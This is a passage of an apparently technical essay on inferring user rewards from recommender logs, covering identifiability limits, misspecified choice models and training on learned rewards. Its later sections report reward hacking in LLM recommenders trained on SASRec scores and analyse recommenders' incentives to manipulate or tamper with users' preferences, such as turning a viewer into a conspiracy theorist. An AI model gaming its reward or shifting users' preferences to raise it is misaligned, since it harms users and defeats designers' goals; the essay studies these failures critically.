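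Simulations could also help if what satisfied the simulated users differed from what they clicked on. The two-selves model would be a good source of such users because the experimenter knows exactly which items they wanted. It would be informative if a method failed on these users, but success would show only that the method works when people err in the way the simulation assumes.

*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* comes closer to checking its inferences against real people. It starts from the observation that clicks often reflect exploring or comparing, and uses a language model to infer a shopper's beliefs from what they chose and passed over. The evaluation uses Amazon shopping sessions from people who also gave interviews, took personality tests and answered surveys about their attitudes to shopping. None of its four tasks measures whether the shoppers were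 happy with what they bought, though the same people could have answered that question. The *MTRec* team say they plan a benchmark with large-scale human studies.

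## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

A company that can't survey its users can't make up for that with a longer log of their choices. Suppose a viewer repeatedly chooses between two videos, A and B, and picks A 73% of the time. A thousand choices are enough to estimate that percentage to within about 3 points, and a million to within about 0.1 points. But quite different rewards predict exactly 73%, including one under which the viewer would be better off with B.

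Getting from a percentage to a reward takes a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, which applies the exponential formula from the maximum-entropy method to a single choice:

P(A) = exp(β r_A) / (exp(β r_A) + exp(β r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two videos, and β (beta) is the viewer's rationality. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks the better video. Only the product β × (r_A − r_B) affects her choices. If she picks A 73% of the time, that product is 1.

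| Assumption about the viewer | Value of A compared with B |
|---|---|
| Rationality 1 | 1 more |
| Rationality 0.5 | 2 more |
| Rationality 1, and A has a temptation bonus of 1.5 | 0.5 less |

In the last row, A's pull counts as 1.5 units when she chooses but brings her no satisfaction, like the potato chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' example. Any given sequence of choices has the same probability in all three rows, so no statistical test on the choices can tell the rows apart.

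More data settles some questions. If the log pools many viewers, the 73% could come from 73 in a hundred viewers who always want A and 27 who always want B. Repeated choices by each viewer would show whether it does. But pooled data can also hide irrationality. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) describes a set of choices between two goods that fits two populations. In one, everybody is rational, but half the people value one good much more highly, relative to the other, than the rest do. In the other, everybody has the same moderate tastes, but half of them choose irrationally. A policy that helps the first population could be wrong for the second, and the paper concludes that judgements about welfare are "never only data-driven".

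### Rewards that lead to the same choices

Even a researcher who knew the viewer's rationality couldn't recover her reward completely. Adding 5 to the rewards of both videos leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the researcher can't tell from her choices whether either video is worth watching at all. This matters if the system also decides how long to keep her watching, because adding 5 to every video's reward but nothing to the reward for closing the app would make longer sessions look better.

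Potential shaping is a more general change that moves reward between steps. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward with

r′ = r + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next situation. Over a session the potentials cancel, much as the values did in the Bellman substitution, leaving a term that depends only on where the session began.

A viewer chooses between the first episode of a series and a film that ends the evening. The first episode has a reward of 0 but leads to a second with a reward of 10, and the film has a reward of 8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, starting the series is worth 9 in total, so she picks it over the film 73% of the time at rationality 1. Shaping the rewards with a potential of 10 after the first episode and 0 everywhere else raises the first episode's reward to 9 and lowers the reward for whatever she does next by 10.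 The second episode then has a reward of 0 and stopping has a reward of −10, so she still prefers to continue, and starting the series is still worth 9 in total. Because both sets of rewards lead to the same choices, her behaviour can't show which episode she enjoyed.

This does no harm until somebody changes γ. Suppose a company trains its recommender with γ = 0.5, the value Xin and colleagues chose for their shops. Under the original reward, A is now worth 5, which is less than the film, but under the shaped reward it is still worth 9, which is more.

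Uncertain outcomes allow a similar exchange. Suppose A is a "surprise me" button that leads to a good video half the time and a bad one otherwise, and B is worth 0. If a good video is worth 4 and a bad one −2, the button is worth 1 on average. It is also worth 1 on average if a good video is worth −2 and a bad one 4. A better recommender that found good videos 90% of the time would raise the button's value to 3.4 under the first reward but lower it to −1.4 under the second.

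Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the Boltzmann model, two rewards lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, or by both. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies, so a company can ignore these differences if the model is right and the company uses the reward with the same discount factor γ and in the same environment.

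Requiring the environment to stay the same is strange for a recommender. Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, for example, inferred users' rewards in order to change the system, which was the users' environment. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee holds after such a change, however small, because the rewards that fit the old behaviour always include some that rank policies in the new environment in opposite, or nearly opposite, ways. This is a worst case, and any sensible designer would assume that viewers prefer good videos, but that assumption doesn't come from their clicks on the button.

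### Preferences and irrationality

The temptation bonus is a harder problem because it requires knowing how the viewer errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included, so the person's policy is π = p(R). They assume the researcher already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add nothing.

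Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. Their proof pairs the reward with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. In the video example, the viewer would still pick A 73% of the time if A were worth 100 less than B but had a temptation bonus of 101. Drawing on earlier work, they add that for any policy a system follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

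Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and merely behaves this way. Others are that they want only to do exactly what they do, or that they want to avoid it and fail every time. One can also take a sensible account of somebody's wants and errors, reverse the reward, and make the planner reverse whatever reward it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the new account predicts the same behaviour with a program that is barely longer.

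The paper also conjectures that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe people's biases in great detail. This argument seems weaker. If those biases helped to produce the behaviour, an account that includes them might still be the shortest way to generate it. This objection doesn't rule out the reversed reward, which is about as simple as the sensible one.

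A poker example in the paper's appendix shows how two opposite rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe the odds favour her. Or she may be fond of him and want him to win, and believe from his confident play that he has four tens. Watching her play when she knows his cards would help distinguish these explanations, but only if one assumes that she then acts on what she wants.

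### Do modest assumptions suffice?

One reply is that a few modest assumptions would rule out reversed rewards, so nobody needs to take them seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann hope something like this is true. They call such assumptions "normative" because the assumptions concern what counts as rational. They argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what somebody else wants.

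*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that infers an agent's preferences together with a short list of possible errors, including false beliefs and inconsistency over time. The experimenters asked people to explain an agent's behaviour in two short episodes, one involving a closed noodle shop. In both, the model's three most likely kinds of explanation matched the people's. This shows that a program can reproduce the assumptions people make about each other, which is useful, but those assumptions could still be wrong.

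If people usually choose what is better for them, a general preference for the worse option is implausible. But the 73% choice rate for video A could still be an exception, since any temptation bonus above 1 would make B the better video. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how strongly video A tempts this viewer.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about anchoring, the bias by which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. An account of somebody's preferences has to specify how large the bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, not just that it exists. Opinions about what is rational also differ between cultures, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

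Modest assumptions may well be enough to infer that taxi drivers dislike hard left turns. But distinguishing a favourite show from a tempting one, as MTRec and the temptation models were meant to do, takes either a stronger assumption about how temptation works or another kind of evidence, such as survey answers.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) claims that knowing a person's behaviour and irrationality would be enough to deduce their preferences. Apart from the ambiguities above, this works for a Boltzmann chooser with a known β and known temptation bonuses. It doesn't work for a viewer who always plays whatever is at the top of the screen, because a researcher could understand that habit perfectly and still learn nothing about her taste.

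### Which errors are harmless?

No model of choice is exactly right, so it matters how wrong a model can be. Skalse and Abate work this out for a researcher who assumes the Boltzmann model when the person behaves differently.

| How the person differs from the assumed model | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|
| Different rationality, the same in every situation | The order of all policies |
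| Rationality that varies between situations | The best policy, but not always the order of the rest |
| A temptation that makes a worse option the most likely choice | Neither is guaranteed |
| A different discount factor | Neither is guaranteed |
| Different beliefs about what follows each choice | Neither is guaranteed |

Mistaking a rationality of 0.5 for 1 does no harm by itself, because it only halves every inferred reward. Many other errors also leave the best policy unchanged, provided that the best option is still the most likely choice in every situation. A viewer who is alert in the morning and careless at night meets this condition, but the tempted viewer doesn't, because she usually picks A when B is better.

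The Boltzmann model tolerates more error than the assumption that people always choose optimally. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the optimality assumption tolerates none. A researcher who assumed optimality would have to interpret a 73/27 split between two videos as a tie, since an optimal chooser would never pick the worse one.

A tiny error in the discount factor can matter a lot because potential shaping can move any amount of reward between steps. If it moves 10 units, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.89 shifts the comparison by 0.1, but if it moves 1,000 units, the same change shifts it by 10. Rewards of that size are implausible, and a method could penalise them, as MTRec does, but the penalty is another assumption about the user. Skalse and Abate also show that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward, but their proof relies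 on people who are nearly indifferent, for whom a mistake matters less.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They do prove that a very small error in the model can cause a very large error in the reward, but their example changes the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under milder conditions, they prove that

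expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

The error in the model is the average KL divergence between the person's choices and the choices the model predicts from the true reward. The number c measures how sharply the data favour one reward over its neighbours. The bound holds only if raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. This condition is reasonable for most simple choices, but Hong and colleagues found a navigation problem where its equivalent fails.

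Hong and colleagues apply the bound to short-sighted people and find that a small error in the discount factor leads to a limited error in the reward. The apparent conflict with Skalse and Abate arises because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward, described by a fixed set of numbers, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every reward that fits the data. The optimistic result therefore applies once somebody has removed the ambiguity about which reward is correct.

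The bound is also hard to use because the model's error depends on the true reward, so a researcher can't calculate it from the log. A researcher who assumes rationality 1 and no temptation will fit the 73% perfectly in all three cases. Given the true reward, the same model would predict 88% if A is worth 2 more (an error of 0.08) and 38% if A is worth 0.5 less (an error of 0.26).

Hong and colleagues could measure such errors in their experiments because they knew the true reward. In one experiment, ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the reward to be inferred was a single number, the pad's position. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model of the players moved from near-perfect flying towards how they actually flew, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. This is good evidence that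 better models of people help, but there is no known true value for a viewer's satisfaction against which to check an inference.

*Human irrationality* (2021) also found that using the wrong model of a person harmed reward inference much more than the person's irrationality did. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is out of sight. A learner using the Boltzmann model infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

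### A viewer who is still learning

People also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. One of its examples is a film recommender whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The user, or learner, experiences a reward after each choice, but the system, or predictor, observes only the choices and has to infer the rewards.

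They first assume that the learner has vanishing regret. Regret here is a technical term for the reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best option:

regret after T choices = T × R(best option) − the sum of the rewards received ≤ f(T)

The function f must grow more slowly than T so that the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. If f(T) = √T, for example, the learner loses at most 10 units over 100 choices and at most 100 units over 10,000, so the maximum average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01 units per choice.

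A predictor can find what such a learner likes simply by guessing, at each step, that her last choice is her favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first guess loses at most 1, and each later guess loses as much as her previous choice did. The total error is therefore at most 1 + f(T), or 101 after 10,000 choices in the example. The predictor can also name a single favourite at the end by taking its most frequent guess. With ten genres, that favourite would be within about 0.1 of the best. For several situations, the paper gives a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of situations.

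An algorithm cannot always recover reward values from choices. A viewer who picks thrillers every time may like all genres equally, or she may like thrillers and get nothing from the rest. She has no regret in either case. With two genres, the paper's proof uses rewards of (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), which are about 0.71 apart. Any guess must be at least 0.35 away from one of them, so the worst-case total error is at least about 3,500 after 10,000 choices. For any algorithm, this error grows in proportion to the number of choices, T.

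The assumption of vanishing regret also means that the guarantee doesn't cover people who keep making the same mistake, such as the viewer with a temptation bonus. If she picks A 73% of the time and A is worth 0.5 less than B, she loses an average of about 0.37 per choice for as long as she continues. Under vanishing regret, a permanent 73/27 split is possible only if the two videos are equally good.

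Abdel Sadek and colleagues get further by assuming a Boltzmann learner. She chooses according to the exponential formula, using her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the true values over time. Because she keeps picking every option now and then, her choices also carry information about the ones she likes less. The predictor counts how often she has chosen each option and works backwards:

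R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − the average of log p over all options)

Here p(a) is the share of her choices that went to option a, and the formula sets the average reward to zero. For shares of 73% and 27%, it gives A and B rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 at rationality 1, and 1 and −1 at rationality 0.5. Her early exploration affects the shares at first, but later choices gradually outweigh it. If her errors add up to no more than about √T, the predictor's total error also grows at roughly that rate, so its average error shrinks.

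The predictor needs to know β, and the guarantee holds only once the learner has tried every option and weakens when she rarely chooses some of them. With two videos chosen in a 73/27 split, sampling error contributes about 0.4 to the bound on each value after 10,000 choices. With the 26,702 items in the RecSys15 shop log, it contributes at least 400 even after a million choices by one person. Since the rewards might differ by only a few units, that bound is useless. Real estimates could be much better than the bound, particularly if the predictor pools information across similar items, but pooling would require a further assumption about which items are similar.

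### From a favourite to a feed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that finding only the best action "might not be very useful in practice". This is especially true of a feed, which has to fill many slots and can't keep showing the same favourite item.

Suppose two viewers both like thrillers best and give them a value of 1. One gives comedies 0.9 and documentaries 0.1, and the other does the reverse. Their favourite genre is enough to choose the top of the feed for both, but putting comedies second would suit only one of them.

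Even a complete ranking leaves some decisions open, because it doesn't show how much better one option is than another. Suppose two viewers have the same ranking, with a thriller worth 1 in first place, but the next-best option is worth 0.1 to one viewer and 0.9 to the other. A new channel is equally likely to be as good as the thriller or worth nothing, so its average value is 0.5. Showing it in second place is a good bet for the first viewer and a poor one for the second.

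The size of the gap also matters when a company combines the inferred reward with another goal. Suppose it adds 1.5 units to B's score because B brings in more advertising revenue. For the viewer who picks A 73% of the time, the feed should show B if A is worth 1 unit more to her than B, but A if the difference is 2 units. So a wrong estimate of her rationality, which made no difference when the feed used only the inferred reward, now changes the recommendation. If the temptation bonus explains her choices, B is better for both her and the company, even though she usually picks A.

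## Training a recommender on an inferred reward

An inferred reward can be accurate for almost every recommendation in a log and still produce a bad recommender. Designers fit the reward to data on the items the old system showed. Training then optimises the policy for that reward, including its errors, so the policy moves towards items whose reward is too high and away from items whose reward is too low. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on its training reward but does badly at what its designers wanted.

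### A small error and a large loss

Suppose a log has 1,000 records, 990 of a documentary with a true reward of 0.5 and ten of a piece of clickbait with a true reward of 0. The inferred reward is correct for the documentary but gives the clickbait 0.9. The average error over the log is only 0.009. Yet a policy that maximises this reward will show the clickbait every time, and the true reward per recommendation will fall from about 0.5 to 0.

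The clickbait overtakes the documentary only if the errors in the two rewards add up to more than 0.5. Since the clickbait is 1% of the log, this can't happen if the average error is below 0.005. If the clickbait appeared once instead of ten times, the error would have to be below 0.0005. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given distribution of data, a low enough error guarantees low regret, meaning that the trained policy performs almost as well as the best possible one. But no single level of error is low enough for every realistic data distribution.

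Thin data also make overrating likely. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study language models trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. If response A is worth 1 more than response C, people still choose C 27% of the time under the usual exponential formula, so a single comparison can easily point the wrong way. They prove that, for any amount of data, there are three-option problems where the data cover the best option well but several standard methods have at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This includes some methods that penalise the model for moving away from its starting point.

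Pessimism is a more direct defence. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) describes work by Jeunen and Goethals, who rank items by a cautious lower estimate of their reward. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) extends the idea from single recommendations to whole lists.

But some errors don't come from having too little data. Suppose a viewer puts up with a trailer, worth −1, because a film worth 10 follows it. If the inferred reward credits the trailer with the value of what comes next, a policy trained on that reward will play trailers forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that this can happen even with the reward that best fits the data. With these values and a one-in-ten chance of a trailer starting at each idle step, the best policy in the paper's example earns an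 average of 0.75 per step, while the trained policy earns −1.

### Staying close to the old policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that people trust an imperfect reward because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have seen. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. They found that this correlation broke down when they optimised a policy for the imperfect reward, both in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control and in training a language model. The resulting policies achieved less true reward than the ones they were meant to improve on.

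They propose penalising the new policy for departing from the old one, and prove that this can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. The usual penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies' choices, but they recommend the chi-squared divergence between the policies' visitation distributions, which rises much faster when the new policy favours something the old one rarely did. In a one-step example, raising clickbait from 1% of recommendations to 50% gives a KL divergence of 1.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 24. If clickbait started at 0.01%, the figures would be 3.9 and about 2,500.

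Such a penalty also makes it harder to promote a good video that the old system neglected. The right strength for the penalty depends on how well the inferred reward correlates with the true one, and a company can't calculate that correlation without measuring satisfaction.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Some recent recommenders are large language models that read a user's history and generate the next item. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several rewards for training one such model, ReRe. The simplest reward is 1 if the model generates the item the user chose next, and 0 otherwise. Almost every attempt receives 0, so they also tried a graded reward, the score that a smaller model called SASRec gives the generated item.

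SASRec learns from many users' histories to predict the next item. Its scores are called collaborative because they use patterns across users. They are an inferred reward in much the same sense as GraphRAG-IRL's reward, which also comes from training a model to predict the next item.

The collaborative reward kept rising during training, even as the recommendations became less accurate. On Amazon's industrial and scientific products, the language model trained with this reward ended up with the right item in its top ten 8.9% of the time, compared with 17.1% when it was trained with the simple reward. It was also less accurate than SASRec, the model that scored its recommendations, which had the right item in its top ten 10.9% of the time.

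Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) also report in *MiniOneRec* that performance dropped significantly when they used SASRec's scores as part of the reward. They suspected reward hacking but didn't test for it. The two papers share four authors and use the same Amazon data, so the second result is only a partial replication.

### What the item average does

Zhuangsheng Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, investigated which part of the score causes the trouble. They first trained a small language model with half a billion parameters on the histories of Amazon shoppers. The model names products by semantic identifiers, which are short codes computed from each product's description. It then generated 16 candidates for each history, SASRec scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. SASRec stayed frozen, so unlike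 the density ratio that Liu and colleagues used, its scores couldn't adjust as the language model changed.

After 400 steps, the recommendations were much more alike. The tests covered 15,750 shoppers for beauty products and 19,679 for sports products. The number of different products that the model ranked first for at least one shopper fell from 1,317 to 837 on Beauty and from 840 to 169 on Sports. The hit rate for the top ten fell only slightly on Beauty, from 0.0851 to 0.0843, or about 13 fewer hits. On Sports it fell from 0.0473 to 0.0418.

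When SASRec ranked the whole catalogue for the same shoppers, it put 3,407 different products first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports, so its own rankings were not the problem.

Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

score for this user and item = the item's average score over many users + the user-specific remainder

They estimated the averages from 4,000 histories. Here is how the split works for two shoppers and two items, with made-up scores:

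| | Shampoo | Beard oil |
|---|---|---|
| First shopper's score | 8 | 2 |
| Second shopper's score | 4 | 5 |
| Item average | 6 | 3.5 |
| First shopper, average removed | 2 | −1.5 |
| Second shopper, average removed | −2 | 1.5 |

Recommending shampoo to both shoppers earns an average reward of 6, and giving each her best item earns 6.5. A policy can therefore collect 92% of the available reward without telling the shoppers apart. Per-item centring, as Li and colleagues call it, corrects this by subtracting each item's average score. Recommending the same item to both shoppers then earns an average of 0, and the personal choices earn 1.75. Standardisation also divides each item's remainder by how much its scores usually vary between users.

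These are the results with semantic identifiers, averaged over three training runs (the first row is a single model):

| Reward | Beauty: different first items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: different first items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,317 | 0.0851 | 840 | 0.0473 |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 0.0849 | 840 | 0.0476 |
| Raw SASRec score | 837 | 0.0843 | 169 | 0.0418 |
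| Item average only | 32 | 0.0318 | 15 | 0.0306 |
| Centred score | 1,830 | 0.0813 | 699 | 0.0433 |
| Standardised score | 1,915 | 0.0818 | 1,652 | 0.0464 |
| Correct item, with a ranking penalty | 1,659 | 0.0876 | 788 | 0.0495 |

This is good evidence that the item average contributes to the collapse. Random rewards left the variety almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the collapse. The effect also grew with the size of the item average. On Beauty, doubling it cut the number of different first items to 358, and halving it raised the number to 1,349. The raw score reduced variety with all four types of scorer tested, on both datasets. Making the KL penalty ten times stronger hardly helped (847 different first items on Beauty and 192 on Sports), though the penalty was still small.

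Pessimism probably wouldn't have helped either. Popular products have plenty of data, so subtracting a margin for uncertainty would mostly lower the scores of rare ones.

Centring removes an item's average score, which contains real information about what people buy. If the second shopper's scores had been 5 for shampoo and 4 for beard oil, centring would still favour the oil, even though SASRec rated the shampoo as her more likely choice. On Beauty, the centred reward produced about 47 fewer hits than the raw score and 60 fewer than the starting model. On Sports, it beat the raw score but not the starting model. Removing only half the average seems a better compromise on Beauty, where it kept the hit rate at 0.0850.

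The last row of the table weakens the case for collaborative rewards in general. A reward based on the correct item, with an added penalty for wrong items that the model ranked highly, had the best hit rate on both datasets without using SASRec. However, it used a higher learning rate, so the comparison isn't quite even. More variety also isn't necessarily better for shoppers, since random recommendations would be varied too.

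### What a held-out log can miss

The hit rate on Beauty barely reflected the loss of more than a third of the first-ranked products. One reason is that a popular product is a fairly safe guess for any shopper. On Sports, Li and colleagues gave every shopper the same list, ordered by SASRec's item averages, and it had about half the hit rate of SASRec's personal rankings (0.0193 against 0.0381).

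An overall average can also hide a drop in hit rate for some groups of shoppers. Among shoppers whose next item was of middling popularity, training on the raw score lowered the hit rate by 9% on Beauty and 56% on Sports. The Sports group had 7,563 people and got about 41 hits instead of 93. Both corrections gave these shoppers a higher hit rate than the raw score did, but on Beauty they lowered it for shoppers whose next item was popular.

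The test also penalises good discoveries. If the centred recommender suggests a little-known soap that a shopper would have loved, it counts as a miss. Where centring lost hits on Beauty, some of the replacements may have been good recommendations of this kind, or all of them may have been worse, and we can't tell which from the log. Accuracy on held-out data catches gross failures, as it did for ReRe, but it is least informative about the unfamiliar recommendations that optimisation tends to produce.

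Simulated users can respond to any recommendation, which makes them useful for finding some of these failures. A researcher can run a policy for thousands of sessions and check whether it keeps recommending the same items. But if a simulator is fitted to a log, its responses to items that people never saw are guesses.

Shu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) try to allow for this in *Reward Balancing Revisited*. Their world model predicts each reward several times, starting from different random noise. The policy trains on the average prediction, minus a penalty when the predictions disagree, plus a bonus for variety. On a dataset of short videos, their method earned a reward of 14.1 per session, against 13.5 for the next best method. The reported spread on each figure was more than 1.5, so the lead may not be reliable.

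The penalty for disagreement among the predictions is sensible, but it can't detect a mistake they all share, such as a high reward for late-night viewing that people regret.

### When a click counts the same for everyone

Optimising engagement can also leave people worse off when nobody is tempted or confused. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows two items at each visit. The user picks whichever of them is worth most to her that day, or leaves them both. Popular items are worth about 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small share p of users, and −1 to the rest:

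value to enthusiasts = (1 − p) / p

If p is 1%, a niche item is worth 99 to one user in a hundred, but its average value over all users is zero, whatever p is.

When offered two popular items, a user picks one of them 84% of the time. Replacing one with a niche item lowers this rate to 76% for most users and raises it to almost 100% for enthusiasts. But each choice counts as one click, whether it is worth 99 to the user or 1. Besbes and colleagues prove that when enthusiasts are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item, so it cannot identify the users who would have loved one.

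The proposed alternative starts with one popular and one niche item. It drops the niche item if the user's choices make it less likely that she is an enthusiast. For a platform with a discount factor of 0.99, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53%, in the limit where enthusiasts become very rare.

The 53% gain depends heavily on the set-up. It goes entirely to a tiny group whose enjoyment grows without limit as the group shrinks, while everyone else loses slightly. A reader who doubts that one person's pleasure in a video can outweigh a hundred other people's has reason to doubt the figure as well. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother range of tastes, and engagement and utility conflicted in only some of them. The more robust finding is that a platform that expects its users to return can lose very little by trying something unusual in one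 of two slots.

### Rewards designed by language-model agents

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents, built mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that propose changes to the reward, training method and network of a live video recommender at YouTube.

The agent responsible for rewards first searches the logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. It then edits the formula that turns users' behaviour into a reward, and the system trains a model on the result. The training losses of two models with different rewards aren't comparable, because some rewards are easier to predict, so the agent compares the models using a proxy, such as how well their predictions correlate with long watches. A second agent chooses the best candidates for experiments on real users, and the results go into a shared record that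 both agents read before making their next proposals. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final measurements.

In one case, the agent added a signal to the reward for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. The new reward raised the main metric for that part of YouTube by 0.17% and a site-wide metric by 0.05%. In another case, the system took two weeks to tune four numbers in an existing reward, after engineers had failed for months to find values that improved both metrics. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months, and the team could run around a hundred experiments a week, compared with at most ten when engineers did the work.

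Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the proxy and the live metrics "is not guaranteed". The live tests are a safeguard because a reward that does well only on the proxy should fail when tested on new behaviour. The frozen SASRec scorer had no such safeguard. The shared record also helps the agents avoid ideas that have failed in this way before.

With so many experiments, some gains can appear by luck. If a hundred useless changes went to live tests, two or three would show a statistically significant gain. The 0.17% gain is probably too far from zero to be luck, but the site-wide gains are closer to zero, and the paper doesn't describe any correction for the number of attempts. Picking the best of many results also tends to exaggerate the effect.

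The choice of live metric matters more. The paper describes its goal as long-term user satisfaction in some places and long-term engagement in others, and it doesn't name the metrics that decide which changes stay. The agents can use survey responses as well as watch time and return visits. If the deciding metrics mostly measure engagement, a reward that made the feed harder to stop watching could pass both the proxy test and the live test.

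## Recommenders that change their users' preferences

When a company infers a reward from its log and trains a recommender on that reward, the recommender affects which subjects users know about, what they enjoy and whom they follow. The next log records the behavior of these users, so the next inferred reward describes people whom the previous one has already influenced. This happens again with every round of training. Most of the methods described so far assume that a person's reward stays the same throughout. Under that assumption, even the viewer who tries several film genres and settles on thrillers is only discovering a taste she already had.

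*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing who its users are. A news site that promotes inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers, and its predictions then improve because the remaining readers are easier to predict. The site can also change the interests of the readers who stay, since people tend to find a false story more believable after seeing it once. In both cases, the company sees accuracy rise and may conclude that its model has improved. Such shifts aren't always bad, since a working collision alarm also changes its own data by preventing crashes.

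### Why planning ahead can favour a new taste

Suppose a viewer clicks on 40% of the documentaries she sees and 10% of the celebrity gossip videos. Once she has seen ten gossip videos, she starts to follow the stories and clicks on 70% of the gossip videos, while still clicking on 40% of the documentaries. The recommender receives a reward of 1 for each click.

Over 100 videos, a feed of documentaries gets 40 clicks on average, while a feed of gossip gets 64, with one from the first ten videos and 63 from the other 90. Their totals are equal after 20 videos. If later clicks are discounted by a factor γ per video, gossip gets the higher discounted total only when γ is above about 0.93.

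Now suppose the company infers a new reward from her clicks, using the Boltzmann model with a rationality of 1 and a reward of 0 for skipping. The reward for documentaries is −0.41 both before and after the change, but the reward for gossip rises from −2.20 to 0.85. The new reward accurately describes what she now clicks on, but nothing in it shows that the recommender produced her taste for gossip. A policy trained on it will therefore show her more gossip, even if that policy doesn't plan ahead.

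Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a starker example, in which Bob would hate to see conspiracy videos but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first video gives a reward of −100, judged by his preferences at the time, and each later one gives +100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore gets the most reward by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. They also prove a more general result for a system that can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. The switch is always worthwhile over a long enough planning horizon if the long-run average reward after it is higher than any the system could get without it.

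Planning less far ahead doesn't remove the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces users' trust later, so a myopic recommender, one that considers only the next response, will favour it. A recommender that plans further ahead may avoid it, which, according to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Other companies are also exploring them. *RecoMind* (2025) trains a recommender in a simulator to maximise engagement over a whole session, and a method from Pinterest, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), credits each recommendation with a discounted sum of the engagement that follows it.

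### Incentive and intent

In the gossip example, the recommender has an incentive to change the viewer's taste only in the sense that doing so would raise its reward. It might never act on that incentive. If it never tried ten gossip videos in a row, it would have no data showing that they raise its reward. But a recommender that picked videos at random could change her taste by accident.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reserve the word "intent" for systems that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how their behaviour affects an objective. Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness or malice, and they stress that attributing it to a system doesn't excuse the designers.

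Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a test for whether a recommender exploits its influence over users' preferences, which they call user tampering. The test doesn't require knowing what the system intends. It compares the system's policy with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations have no effect on preferences. If the two policies would make different recommendations in some situation, the system's policy is tampering with users. Researchers can run this test in a simulator but not on the real public.

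### Simulated influence

Krueger and colleagues found that setting γ to 0, so that training ignores the future, can fail to remove the incentive. In their test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now but raises it by a full point in the next round. A program that ignores the future should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did.

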